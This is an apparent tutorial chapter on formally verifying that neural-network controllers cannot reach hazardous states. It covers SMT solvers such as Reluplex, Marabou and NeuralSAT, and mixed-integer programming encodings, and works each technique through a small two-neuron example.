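# Proving that systems with neural networks cannot reach hazardous states: satisfiability modulo theories, mixed-integer programming and global optimisation

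## What it means to prove that a hazardous state cannot occur

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, circuit or machine meets its specification. Engineers have applied it to conventional software and hardware for decades, and more recently to systems that contain neural networks. For these systems, the central question is whether any permitted input or starting state in a model of the system can lead to a hazard. Three techniques can be used to prove the answer. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) treats finding the worst case as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Global optimisation bounds a function over a whole region instead of sampling it.

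Proof is needed because training fits a network to a finite set of examples in the hope that it will behave sensibly on all other inputs, whereas a programmer writes a conventional controller rule by rule. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that networks can react wrongly to even slight changes in their inputs, and that nobody can reason through a large one by hand.

### From a hazard to a hazard set

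The systems considered here consist of sensors, a learned component and a plant. The sensors measure the surroundings, and the learned component, here a neural network, turns the measurements into a command. The plant is the physical process that the command acts on, such as an aircraft or a power grid. Its response changes what the sensors measure next, and the cycle repeats. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which compares verification tools for such systems, describes the plant with the equation dx/dt = f(x, u), where x is the state (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the command that the network computes from x. In most of the report's test problems, the network computes u at fixed intervals.

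A solver can work with a hazard such as "the aircraft come too close" only if it is defined mathematically. One of the test problems in that comparison defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. If h is the difference in altitude and d the horizontal distance, both in feet, the hazard set consists of all states with |h| < 100 and d < 500.

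In another of their problems, a car follows a second car under cruise control. The required gap is 10 + 1.4v, where v is the speed of the following car, so it is 52 at the set speed of 30. The hazard set contains every state with a smaller gap, including many in which the cars are nowhere near touching. Somebody has to choose this set, and the proof covers only the set they choose. A set that is too small leaves out dangerous states, while one that is too large may lead the solver to report a violation in a system that is safe in practice.

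A hazard set most directly defines a property of the closed loop, which is the network and the plant acting on each other over time. In the cruise-control problem, the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the following car between 10 and 11, with speeds in narrow ranges, and the lead car suddenly brakes. The property is that, from every such start, the state stays outside the hazard set for the next 5 seconds.

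Open-loop analysis covers a single evaluation of the network alone. An engineer must first use some judgement to translate the hazard into a requirement on the network's output. Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of its networks takes five measurements and scores five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One of their properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead, within set ranges of distance and speed. This is clearly desirable, but it constrains only the advisories, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that aircraft following them avoid collision.

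The two kinds of analysis can share the same solvers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed loop in discrete time as x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), where π is the network. One step of the loop is therefore a function from states to states, and a solver that accepts π can often accept this combined function too. Some designers build the plant's equations into the network file. For example, the cersyve benchmark, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), encodes each task's dynamics, constraints and control policy as a single network that the solver can process like any other. Readers of a published proof therefore need to check whether it covers the control network alone or the combined function.

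### The network and the property

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers and never back again. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Layer i therefore computes

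h_i = ReLU(W_i h_(i−1) + b_i),

where h_0 is the input, and the last layer usually omits the ReLU. Training fixes the weights, and verification takes them as given. Without the ReLUs the whole network would collapse into a single linear formula and the worst case would be easy to find. Nearly all the difficulty of verification comes from the bend at zero.

A property is a statement of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies this condition". Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

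x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y,

where X is the input region, f the network and Y the set of acceptable outputs. In the simplest case X is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A counterexample is an input x in X for which f(x) lies outside Y. For a closed loop, a counterexample is a trajectory: a permitted starting state from which the system runs into the hazard set.

### Asking for the violation

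Solvers take the negation of this property and search for an input in X whose output is unsafe. If the solver finds one, the problem is satisfiable and the property is false. If the solver establishes that no such input exists, the problem is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. Newcomers tend to read these results the wrong way round because "satisfiable" sounds like good news, but here it means that the hazard is reachable.

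The query negates the ACAS Xu property by keeping the input region (intruder directly ahead, distance and speeds within set ranges) and adding the condition that the score of "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. An input that meets all these conditions would be a case of the forbidden advisory.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the standard format for such queries. A query declares a network's inputs and outputs and lists assertions about them, typically limits on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. The query is satisfiable if at least one input makes every assertion true. The network's weights are stored in a separate file so that engineers can verify the same file they later install.

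The following small network will serve as the worked example for all three techniques. It has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output.

- Inputs: x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1
- Before the ReLUs: z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- After the ReLUs: h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- Output: y = h1 + h2
- Hazard: y ≥ 2.5

The property is that y stays below 2.5 for every pair of inputs in the square. The solver checks whether any x1 and x2 between −1 and 1 give y ≥ 2.5. The maximum of y is 2, so the correct verdict is "unsatisfiable". If the hazard were y ≥ 1.5, the verdict would be "satisfiable", with a counterexample that anyone can check by hand, since the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and y = 2.

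### What the verdicts mean

A solver can also stop without an answer. "Timeout" means that the allotted time ran out. Ladner and colleagues allow 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu query in their competition, whereas Katz and colleagues had let some run for many hours. "Unknown" means that the method finished but its estimates were too coarse to decide. For example, suppose a solver can show only that y in the small network never exceeds 3. That bound does not rule out 2.5, and it does not provide an input that reaches 2.5 either. Neither verdict is evidence of safety, even after a long search, because the search may not have reached the part of the region where a violation lies.

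A method is sound if the property holds whenever the method says "proved", and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that printed "unknown" every time would be sound. Completeness takes computing time, and many tools give some of it up. Liu and colleagues cover methods that are all sound but not all complete. The incomplete ones mostly get their speed from a relaxation, which is a simpler, larger set of behaviours that contains the network's true ones.

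*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) applies a relaxation to a closed-loop system by computing a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. If this set does not overlap the hazard set, the modelled system cannot reach a hazardous state. If the two sets overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist of states that the system never reaches. The optimisation can stop at any iteration and still return a valid set, so stopping early reduces precision without affecting soundness.

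### Proof, testing and statistical guarantees

A test runs the system on one input and checks the result. It can disprove a property, but no number of tests can prove one when the region contains infinitely many inputs. Earlier certification work on the collision-avoidance system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues called insufficient to prove that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour.

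If the threshold for the small network is moved to y ≥ 1.99, the hazard is reachable, but only from about one part in 400 of the input square. A hundred inputs drawn at random would all miss it with a probability of about 78 per cent. Searches that climb towards high outputs would find it at once in a case this easy, but failing to find a hazard still does not prove that none exists. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, samples the inputs, improves the most extreme ones by optimisation, and reports "unsatisfiable" if the range of outputs found stays clear of the hazard. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because a range built from samples can err only by being too small.

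For a closed loop, even a violation seen in simulation may not be real, because a simulator only approximates the plant's differential equations. The developers of CORA, one of the tools that Sasaki and colleagues compare, simulate random runs first. When a run enters the hazard set, they repeat it with a rigorous method before they report a violation.

A statistical guarantee lies between testing and proof. It bounds the probability of failure with a stated level of confidence. If n independent trials produce no failure, then with 95 per cent confidence the failure probability is below roughly 3/n, which is 2 in a million for 1.5 million encounters. The bound holds only if the trials are drawn independently from the distribution of situations that the system will meet in service, which is hard to arrange and even harder to check. It also allows for a small region of inputs where the system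 always fails, and unusual traffic or an adversary could bring the system into that region. A proof covers every input, so it needs no assumption about how likely each one is.

Statistical methods, however, scale better. The tool NNV includes one based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of known cases to compute a range that new cases will fall into with a chosen probability. NNV's developers report that it handles larger networks and input regions better than the tool's exact methods do, but provides "only probabilistic guarantees". If no exact solver can finish on a network, this may well be the best guarantee available. Proofs also have limits, since they cover only the region X and the model as specified, and the real system may not match them.

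### How the three techniques reached neural networks

SMT was the first of these methods to be applied to neural networks. In papers from 2010 and 2012, cited in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Pulina and Tacchella used existing general-purpose solvers and managed at most 20 hidden neurons. In 2017, Katz and colleagues built a solver around the ReLU and proved properties of networks with 300 ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) concluded that verification has much to gain from solvers designed for networks. Ehlers independently reached a similar view in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), but the resulting tool was still fragile and often ran out of time on hard properties.

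Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) followed within months. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017), Lomuscio and Maganti wrote the question as a mixed-integer program and passed it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that industry already used for other purposes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied the technique to the robustness of classifiers the same year. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) addressed how to formulate such programs better.

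Global optimisation is an older field that has been applied to neural networks in different ways. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska used it to compute the range of a network's outputs in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). Schweidtmann and Mitsos used it to optimise larger problems with networks embedded in them. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) then showed how to turn verifiers that return yes or no into optimisers that return the largest or smallest output.

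By 2026 the boundaries between these approaches had largely disappeared. α,β-CROWN, which won that year's competition, bounds a network's output over a region, splits the region where the bound is too loose, and uses a MILP formulation on smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, takes its search method from SMT and uses Gurobi for the arithmetic. The competition, held every year since 2020, tests networks in the open loop. The comparison by Sasaki and colleagues, in its eighth edition in 2026, is its closed-loop counterpart.

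## Satisfiability modulo theories: searching the cases with logic and arithmetic

The equation h = max(0, z) is a choice between two linear cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0).

Each neuron has two phases, active in the left-hand case and inactive in the right-hand case. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and an ordinary linear-programming routine can check whether any permitted input reaches the hazard. But a network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of phases, and for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network that number has 91 digits.

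SMT solvers do not need to check many of these combinations. Some neurons' inputs keep the same sign over the entire input region, so the solver has to consider both phases only for the unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign. When a contradiction depends on the phases of only a few neurons, the solver can also rule out every other combination that includes those phases.

### Guessing, checking and remembering

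An SMT solver contains a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each a set of alternatives of which at least one must be true. The basic procedure, DPLL, dates from 1961 and is named after the initials of its four inventors. It guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. If the formula contains the clause "a or b" and the guess makes a false, then b must be true, which may settle other clauses. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver goes back and tries the opposite value. If it runs out of values to try, the formula is unsatisfiable.

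Modern solvers also work out why a guess failed. Suppose a solver has made ten guesses when it reaches a contradiction, but only two of them, "a is true" and "c is false", contributed to it. The solver adds the clause "a is false or c is true" to its list and never tries that pair again. This technique, called conflict-driven clause learning, also lets the solver jump back over guesses irrelevant to the contradiction instead of undoing them one at a time.

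DPLL(T) extends the procedure to arithmetic, with T standing for "theory". Each logical variable represents an arithmetic statement, such as z ≥ 0. The SAT solver chooses which statements to assume, and a separate theory solver checks whether they can all hold at once for some real numbers. If they cannot, a new clause rules out that combination. The theory solver can also pass on consequences of the current assumptions, for example that another neuron must be active.

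### The two-neuron network

In the small network from the previous section, x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, and the output is y = h1 + h2. The hazard is y ≥ 2.5. Since z1 and z2 each range from −2 to 2, neither h1 nor h2 can exceed 2.

The solver might start by assuming that the first neuron is inactive. Then z1 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0, so y = h2, which is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5 whether or not the second neuron is active, so a single check rules out two of the four combinations. The solver records the clause "neuron 1 is active" and next assumes that the second neuron is inactive, with z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0. Then y = z1, which is also at most 2, so this combination is ruled out too. In the last combination, both neurons are active and y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is again at most 2. No combinations remain, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" and the property holds.

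A recorded clause is more useful when the solver identifies the cause of the contradiction more precisely. At the second check, the solver assumed that neuron 1 was active and neuron 2 was inactive. The contradiction needs only h2 = 0 and the limit h1 ≤ 2, which is true in either phase of neuron 1. The solver can therefore record the clause "neuron 2 is active", which is stronger than a clause that forbids only the assumed pair. The stronger clause makes no difference in this example, but it matters a great deal in a large network, because each unnecessary neuron in a clause halves the number of combinations that the clause excludes.

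### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The obvious way to use SMT is to write each ReLU as a choice between two cases and give the formula to an existing solver. Katz and colleagues tried this on two ACAS Xu networks, with eight simple queries and a four-hour limit per query. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 93 seconds on the slowest. Every query was satisfiable, so the comparison measures how fast a solver finds an example but gives little evidence of how fast it proves that none exists.

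Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") handles the ReLU in the arithmetic instead of the logic. It builds on the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations but may fall outside the variables' upper or lower limits. When a variable is outside its limits, simplex moves it back inside and adjusts the variables that depend on it. If the variable is itself defined by an equation, simplex first rearranges that equation, a step called a pivot, so that another variable can be adjusted within its limits to make the correction. If no variable in the equation can be adjusted this way, the constraints contradict each other.

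Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, allows one more kind of temporary violation. It stores each neuron as two variables, z for the value before the ReLU and h for the value after it, and temporarily lets h differ from max(0, z). It repairs a broken pair by setting either h to max(0, z) or z to h.

The table shows how this works on the small network when the hazard is y ≥ 1.5, which is reachable. Every variable starts at zero. Each row gives the values after one step, and the last column gives the violation that the next step repairs.

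| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| Raise y, using h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
| Raise z1, using x1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1, using x2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h2 differs from ReLU(z2) |
| Raise h2, which lowers h1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | h1 differs from ReLU(z1) |
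| Raise h1, which raises y | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | nothing |

The last row is a counterexample, in which the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 gives y = 2. Reluplex reached it without fixing the phase of any ReLU. Other orders of repair are possible, and some take longer or keep returning to the same assignments.

Repairs cannot settle the original hazard, y ≥ 2.5, because no valid assignment exists. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron. When a neuron's count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues found by experiment, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. This guarantees that the search ends and concentrates the splitting on neurons that need repeated repairs.

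Between these steps, Reluplex tightens the variables' limits. If the equations imply that z is always positive, the neuron must be active and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs often meant that the rest needed no split. Tightened limits can also expose a contradiction several splits after the one it follows from. If eight nested splits are in force and the contradiction follows from the fifth, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together.

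General SMT solvers compute with exact fractions, but Reluplex uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large query can need millions of pivots. The resulting rounding errors can make its verdicts less reliable.

### What Marabou changed

Marabou started as a new implementation of Reluplex, but the version described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) uses DeepSoI by default instead. DeepSoI adds up the amounts by which the current values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero, at which point the values are a solution. Fixing one neuron in Reluplex may break its neighbour, as in the fifth row of the table, whereas DeepSoI evaluates each change by its effect on the total. If the solver has to split, it picks the neuron with the largest estimated effect on the total.

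Marabou also introduces a variable a = h − z for each ReLU, which is never negative. Requiring a ≤ 0 makes the neuron active, and requiring h ≤ 0 makes it inactive. A split therefore changes one limit and leaves the equations unchanged. By the developers' own measurement, this cut the running time of the simplex engine by more than half. At each new state of the search, Marabou also propagates the current limits through the network layer by layer, and the search then uses the tighter limits that result.

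Wu and colleagues compared version 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, using one processor core and a one-hour time limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes.

### Bringing clause learning back

When Marabou 2.0 appeared, its developers were still working to add full clause learning. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, argued that this was what SMT-based verifiers mainly lacked. Reluplex and its successors had handled the cases inside the theory solver, which avoided an explosion of logical cases but lost many of the techniques that let SMT solvers handle large problems.

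Their tool, NeuralSAT, goes back to one logical variable per ReLU. It guesses a phase, then uses linear programming and a relaxation of the remaining ReLUs to test whether the hazard is still possible. If it is not, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. If it is, the same calculation may show that other neurons are now stuck in one phase, and NeuralSAT fixes those. Checking every neuron for this at every step is reputed to be wasteful in SMT solving, but here it added only about 4 per cent to the running time on average.

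NeuralSAT also restarts its search after exploring 300 branches or spending 50 seconds. It abandons its guesses and begins again in a different order, but keeps all the clauses it has learned. On 60 deliberately hard image-classification problems, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. This shows that restarting helps when the learned clauses are kept, but because both versions learned clauses, it doesn't show how much the clauses themselves contribute. Duong and colleagues argue that restarting without them would only change the order of the search, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

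They also point out that a typical learned clause in their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, mentions only 16 of them and so rules out 2^62448 combinations. That number is correct, but it is only one in 65,536 of the network's 2^62464 combinations, so a proof still needs many clauses or strong bounds.

The gains appear mainly on larger networks. In the same evaluation, the 2021 version of Marabou proved 138 ACAS Xu properties and NeuralSAT proved 137. On small digit classifiers, Marabou proved 35 and NeuralSAT 34. However, Marabou could not handle the larger image networks. Across all the benchmarks, NeuralSAT proved 411 properties and α,β-CROWN, which did not learn clauses in the version tested, proved 452. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeuralSAT later came second of seven tools.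 Ladner and colleagues list the same version of NeuralSAT's code for 2026.

Clause learning should help most on unsatisfiable queries, because proving that no counterexample exists requires ruling out every case, while a search can stop at the first counterexample. The results for *DeepCDCL* (2024), a separate clause-learning verifier, fit this expectation. It beat Marabou on most ACAS Xu and digit-recognition queries, and its advantage was clearest on the unsatisfiable ones.

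PICID (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) joins Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and derives short clauses from the arithmetic using Farkas' lemma. The lemma says that whenever a set of linear equations and limits has no solution, some weighted sum of the equations contradicts the limits. With both neurons of the small network active, the equations add up to y − 2·x1 = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and 2·x1 is at most 2, so the left-hand side is at least 0.5. PICID traces each limit used in such a sum back to its origin, which is either the query or an earlier split, and puts only those splits in the clause. The weighted sums also serve as a record that an independent program can check.

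Solvers outside the SMT tradition now also use this idea. If r is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, the inequality r1 − r2 ≤ 0 rules out neuron 1 being active while neuron 2 is inactive, just as a clause would. α,β-CROWN now collects such inequalities from failed branches and adds them to its bounds.

### Reusing conflicts, and finding them early

Engineers usually run several related queries on a verifier. To find the largest disturbance that a classifier tolerates, for example, they try one size, then a larger or smaller one, and so on. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) modified Marabou to reuse learned clauses from earlier queries.

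A clause remains valid only if the new query's input region and set of forbidden outputs both lie inside those of the old query. In the small network, the clause "neuron 1 is active" came from the hazard y ≥ 2.5. It still holds for y ≥ 2.7, or for a smaller square of inputs. It is false for y ≥ 1.5, because the input x1 = 0.9, x2 = −1 gives y = 1.9 while z1 is negative and neuron 1 is therefore inactive. A solver that reused the clause for this query could miss real counterexamples.

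Elsaleh and colleagues measured the effect on three tasks. One was to search for the largest tolerable disturbance in 1,000 images of digits. The average search time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a 1.35-fold speed-up. The number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to 185, so most were still unsolved.

The biggest gain came from a spacecraft-docking problem. The queries checked a Lyapunov function, which must decrease along the system's trajectories to show that the spacecraft settles where it should. Whenever a query ran out of time, the verifier split the input region in half and passed the clauses to both halves. Average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92. These averages cover the 491 queries that needed splitting and exclude 189 easier ones, where there was nothing to reuse. In the remaining task, which looks for a small set of pixels that is enough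 to determine a classifier's decision, the final sets barely shrank, from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels on average.

All these methods learn from a contradiction only after reaching it, whereas Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, derive facts in advance. Their procedure assumes each phase of each unstable neuron in turn and runs a quick, rough bound calculation. If a phase leads to a contradiction, the neuron must be in the opposite phase. If it forces another neuron into one phase, the procedure records the implication. The solver then uses these implications during its search and to shorten learned clauses.

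On the small network, the procedure would find that both neurons must be active for y to reach 2.5. This fixes both phases, so y = 2·x1, and the proof is complete without guessing either phase. Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou and α,β-CROWN and report proving up to 34 per cent more queries unsatisfiable.

### Curved functions and delta-decisions

Simplex handles only linear equations and inequalities. Many networks use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the equations of a plant often contain sines and cosines. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for every formula that combines arithmetic with sines over all the real numbers.

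dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, gets round this by answering a slightly looser question. The user gives every variable a finite range and picks a small positive number δ. Write each constraint in the form f ≥ 0 or f = 0. The δ-weakened formula replaces f ≥ 0 with f ≥ −δ, and f = 0 with |f| ≤ δ. dReal then gives one of two answers:

- "unsat" means that the original formula has no solution
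- "delta-sat" means that the weakened formula has a solution

The original formula may or may not have a solution when the answer is "delta-sat". If only the weakened formula has a solution, the definition permits either "delta-sat" or "unsat".

Suppose the hazard in the small network is y ≥ 2.001 and δ is 0.01. The true maximum is 2, so the hazard cannot occur. But the weakened condition is y ≥ 1.991, which the network can reach, so dReal may answer "delta-sat". If the hazard is y ≥ 2.5 instead, the margin is large enough that dReal must answer "unsat".

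Safety engineers can rely on "unsat" because it proves that the original formula has no solution. "Delta-sat" means that the system either reaches the hazard or comes within a small numerical tolerance, δ, of the conditions for it. An engineer can then test the reported values in the original formula, try a smaller δ, or decide that a system so close to the limit needs a redesign anyway. dReal reaches these answers by searching through boxes of values. It computes the range that each function can take over a box, discards the box if some constraint cannot hold anywhere in it, and otherwise shrinks or halves it. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so the method suits small networks with few inputs.

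For sigmoids, Marabou instead encloses the curve between straight lines and solves the resulting linear problem. If the solution does not lie on the curve, Marabou adds lines that exclude that solution and solves again. An "unsatisfiable" answer is valid in any round because the curve always lies between the lines, but the rounds may never end.

### Networks in finite arithmetic

So far we have assumed real-number arithmetic, which computers can only approximate. Many devices run quantised networks, which store weights and values as small integers to save memory and power. In a signed 8-bit register, 100 + 100 gives −56, or 127 if the program clips results at the maximum. A proof over the real numbers cannot detect these errors because it takes the sum to be 200.

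SMT solvers offer a theory of bit-vectors for such cases. It represents every number as a fixed-length string of bits and reproduces addition, multiplication, overflow and rounding exactly as the processor performs them. The solver usually translates these operations into logic gates and passes the circuit to a SAT solver, so the result applies to the integer program itself. This takes a lot of computation, because one multiplication becomes many gates and the linear structure that makes simplex fast is lost.

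A related theory covers floating-point numbers and models the rounding after every operation. Because of this rounding, adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different result, so a proof for one order of operations does not automatically cover a graphics processor that uses another. Wu and colleagues describe an intermediate approach for quantised networks, which keeps Marabou's real arithmetic and adds rounding and clipping constraints where the network rounds and clips.

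### Properties with logical structure

Most tools in the yearly competition take a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. An SMT solver accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over constraints that its theories cover, including constraints on neurons inside the network or on several copies of the network. This flexibility, rather than speed, is now the strongest reason to choose an SMT solver.

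Decima is a neural network that schedules jobs on shared computing clusters. Wu and colleagues report on a fairness property requiring that no user can get a job scheduled earlier by lying about the resources it needs. The property compares the network's response to an honest request with its response to a false one. The solver Marabou proved the property for the vast majority of the job profiles examined and found violations in others.

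Another study used Marabou to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation. The query contained k copies of the control network, joined by constraints that described how each action changed the robot's position. A further constraint required the final state to equal the initial state. Any solution is a loop and includes the exact starting state that produces it. Marabou found loops where gradient-based searches had found none, and the researchers later saw the real robot follow them.

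## Mixed-integer linear programming: computing the exact worst case, with power grids as the example

An SMT solver decides whether the output of the small network can reach 2.5. A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver can compute the largest output over the whole input region, which answers the same question and also shows by how much the property holds or fails. If the maximum is 2, the property holds with a margin of 0.5. If it is 2.6, the property fails, but the output never exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1.

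A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer program for verification adds variables that can only be 0 or 1, one for each unstable neuron, because a linear model cannot otherwise represent the bend in a ReLU.

### One binary variable per neuron

Take a neuron whose input z always lies between a negative lower limit l and a positive upper limit u. Its output h = max(0, z) satisfies four inequalities, in which a is either 0 or 1:

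- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a

If a = 1, the third inequality becomes h ≤ z. Together with the second, it forces h = z, so the neuron is active. If a = 0, the fourth becomes h ≤ 0, which forces h = 0, so the neuron is inactive. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect, because z always lies between l and u.

This is called a "big-M" encoding, after the letter textbooks use for a constant large enough to switch a constraint off. Here the constants are −l and u. They can be larger than necessary but must not be too small. If an engineer set u = 1 for the first neuron of the small network, the model would exclude the input x1 = x2 = 1, where z1 = 2, and a proof could miss a hazard there.

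### Relaxing, branching and stopping early

The solver starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The third and fourth inequalities then amount to

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

which is the straight line from h = 0 at z = l to h = u at z = u. With h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, it encloses a triangle that contains the ReLU's two straight pieces. This triangle is the relaxation of the neuron.

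In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so h1 ≤ z1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1. Adding these gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. One relaxed solution that reaches 3 is x1 = 1, x2 = 0, with h1 = h2 = 1.5 and both binary variables at 0.75. The real network gives y = 2 for this input, so the relaxation cannot determine whether the hazard y ≥ 2.5 is reachable.

The solver now branches. It picks a neuron, solves one linear program with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and repeats this for each case it cannot yet discard.

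| Case | Largest y in the relaxation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 3 | Split on neuron 1 |
| Neuron 1 inactive | 2 | Discard |
| Neuron 1 active | 3 | Split on neuron 2 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | 2 | Discard |
| Both active | 2 | Discard |

Solving five linear programs shows that no case allows more than 2. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 reaches 2, so 2 is the exact maximum.

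During the search, the solver tracks the highest output it has found for an actual input and the highest bound among the cases still open. The true maximum lies between these two numbers, and their difference is the optimality gap. After the first linear program in the table, the solver can run x1 = 1, x2 = 0 through the network and obtain 2, so the maximum is between 2 and 3. If the solver stops there, the upper bound is still valid because the open cases together cover every input that could give a higher output. If the hazard were y ≥ 3.5, the upper bound of 3 would already prove that the network cannot reach it.

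When an engineer stops a solver early, only the upper bound can prove that the output stays below the threshold of 2.5. The bound is still 3, so it does not yet prove this. The best output found so far, 2, is below the threshold, but it is only a test result.

Solvers also tighten the relaxation with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every actual solution satisfies but the current relaxed solution does not. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that the triangle is the best possible relaxation if only the limits of z are known, but that knowing how z depends on the previous layer allows further constraints. In the small network, z1 = x1 + x2 and x1 is at most 1, so h1 ≤ 1 + x2 in either phase. Similarly, h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding these inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without branching.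 Large networks have far too many such inequalities to add them all, so solvers look for the ones that the current relaxed solution violates.

### Why tight limits decide the running time

Suppose the engineer had not worked out the ranges of z1 and z2 and had entered −10 and 10 instead. The encoding would still be correct, and complete branching would still give 2. But the relaxation would allow h ≤ z/2 + 5 for each neuron, and the first bound on y would be 11 instead of 3. Splitting on neuron 1 would give bounds of 6 and 7, so the solver could not discard either case and would have to examine all four combinations, solving seven linear programs instead of five. The difference is trivial for two neurons, but in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, a case that the solver fails to discard early can contain an enormous number of further cases.

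The cheapest way to find limits is interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of each input separately. For y it gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2 + 2 = 4. The relaxation gives 3, and the full MILP gives 2, each at a higher cost. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(y − 3.5). According to interval arithmetic its input could be as high as 0.5, so the neuron needs a binary variable. The relaxation lowers this limit to −0.5, which means that the neuron is always inactive and needs none. (Bound propagation, a family of methods between these two in cost and precision, belongs to global optimisation.)

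Tjeng and colleagues built their verifier, MIPVerify, around this trade-off. It uses interval arithmetic first and solves linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. It computes the limits over the small region around the given image, not over all possible images. It also keeps l and u separate, whereas three of the four earlier MILP verifiers used −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u. For a neuron with l = −10 and u = 0.1, the triangle with the true limits allows h to reach about 0.1 at z = 0, while the triangle with limits of −10 and 10 allows it to reach 5.

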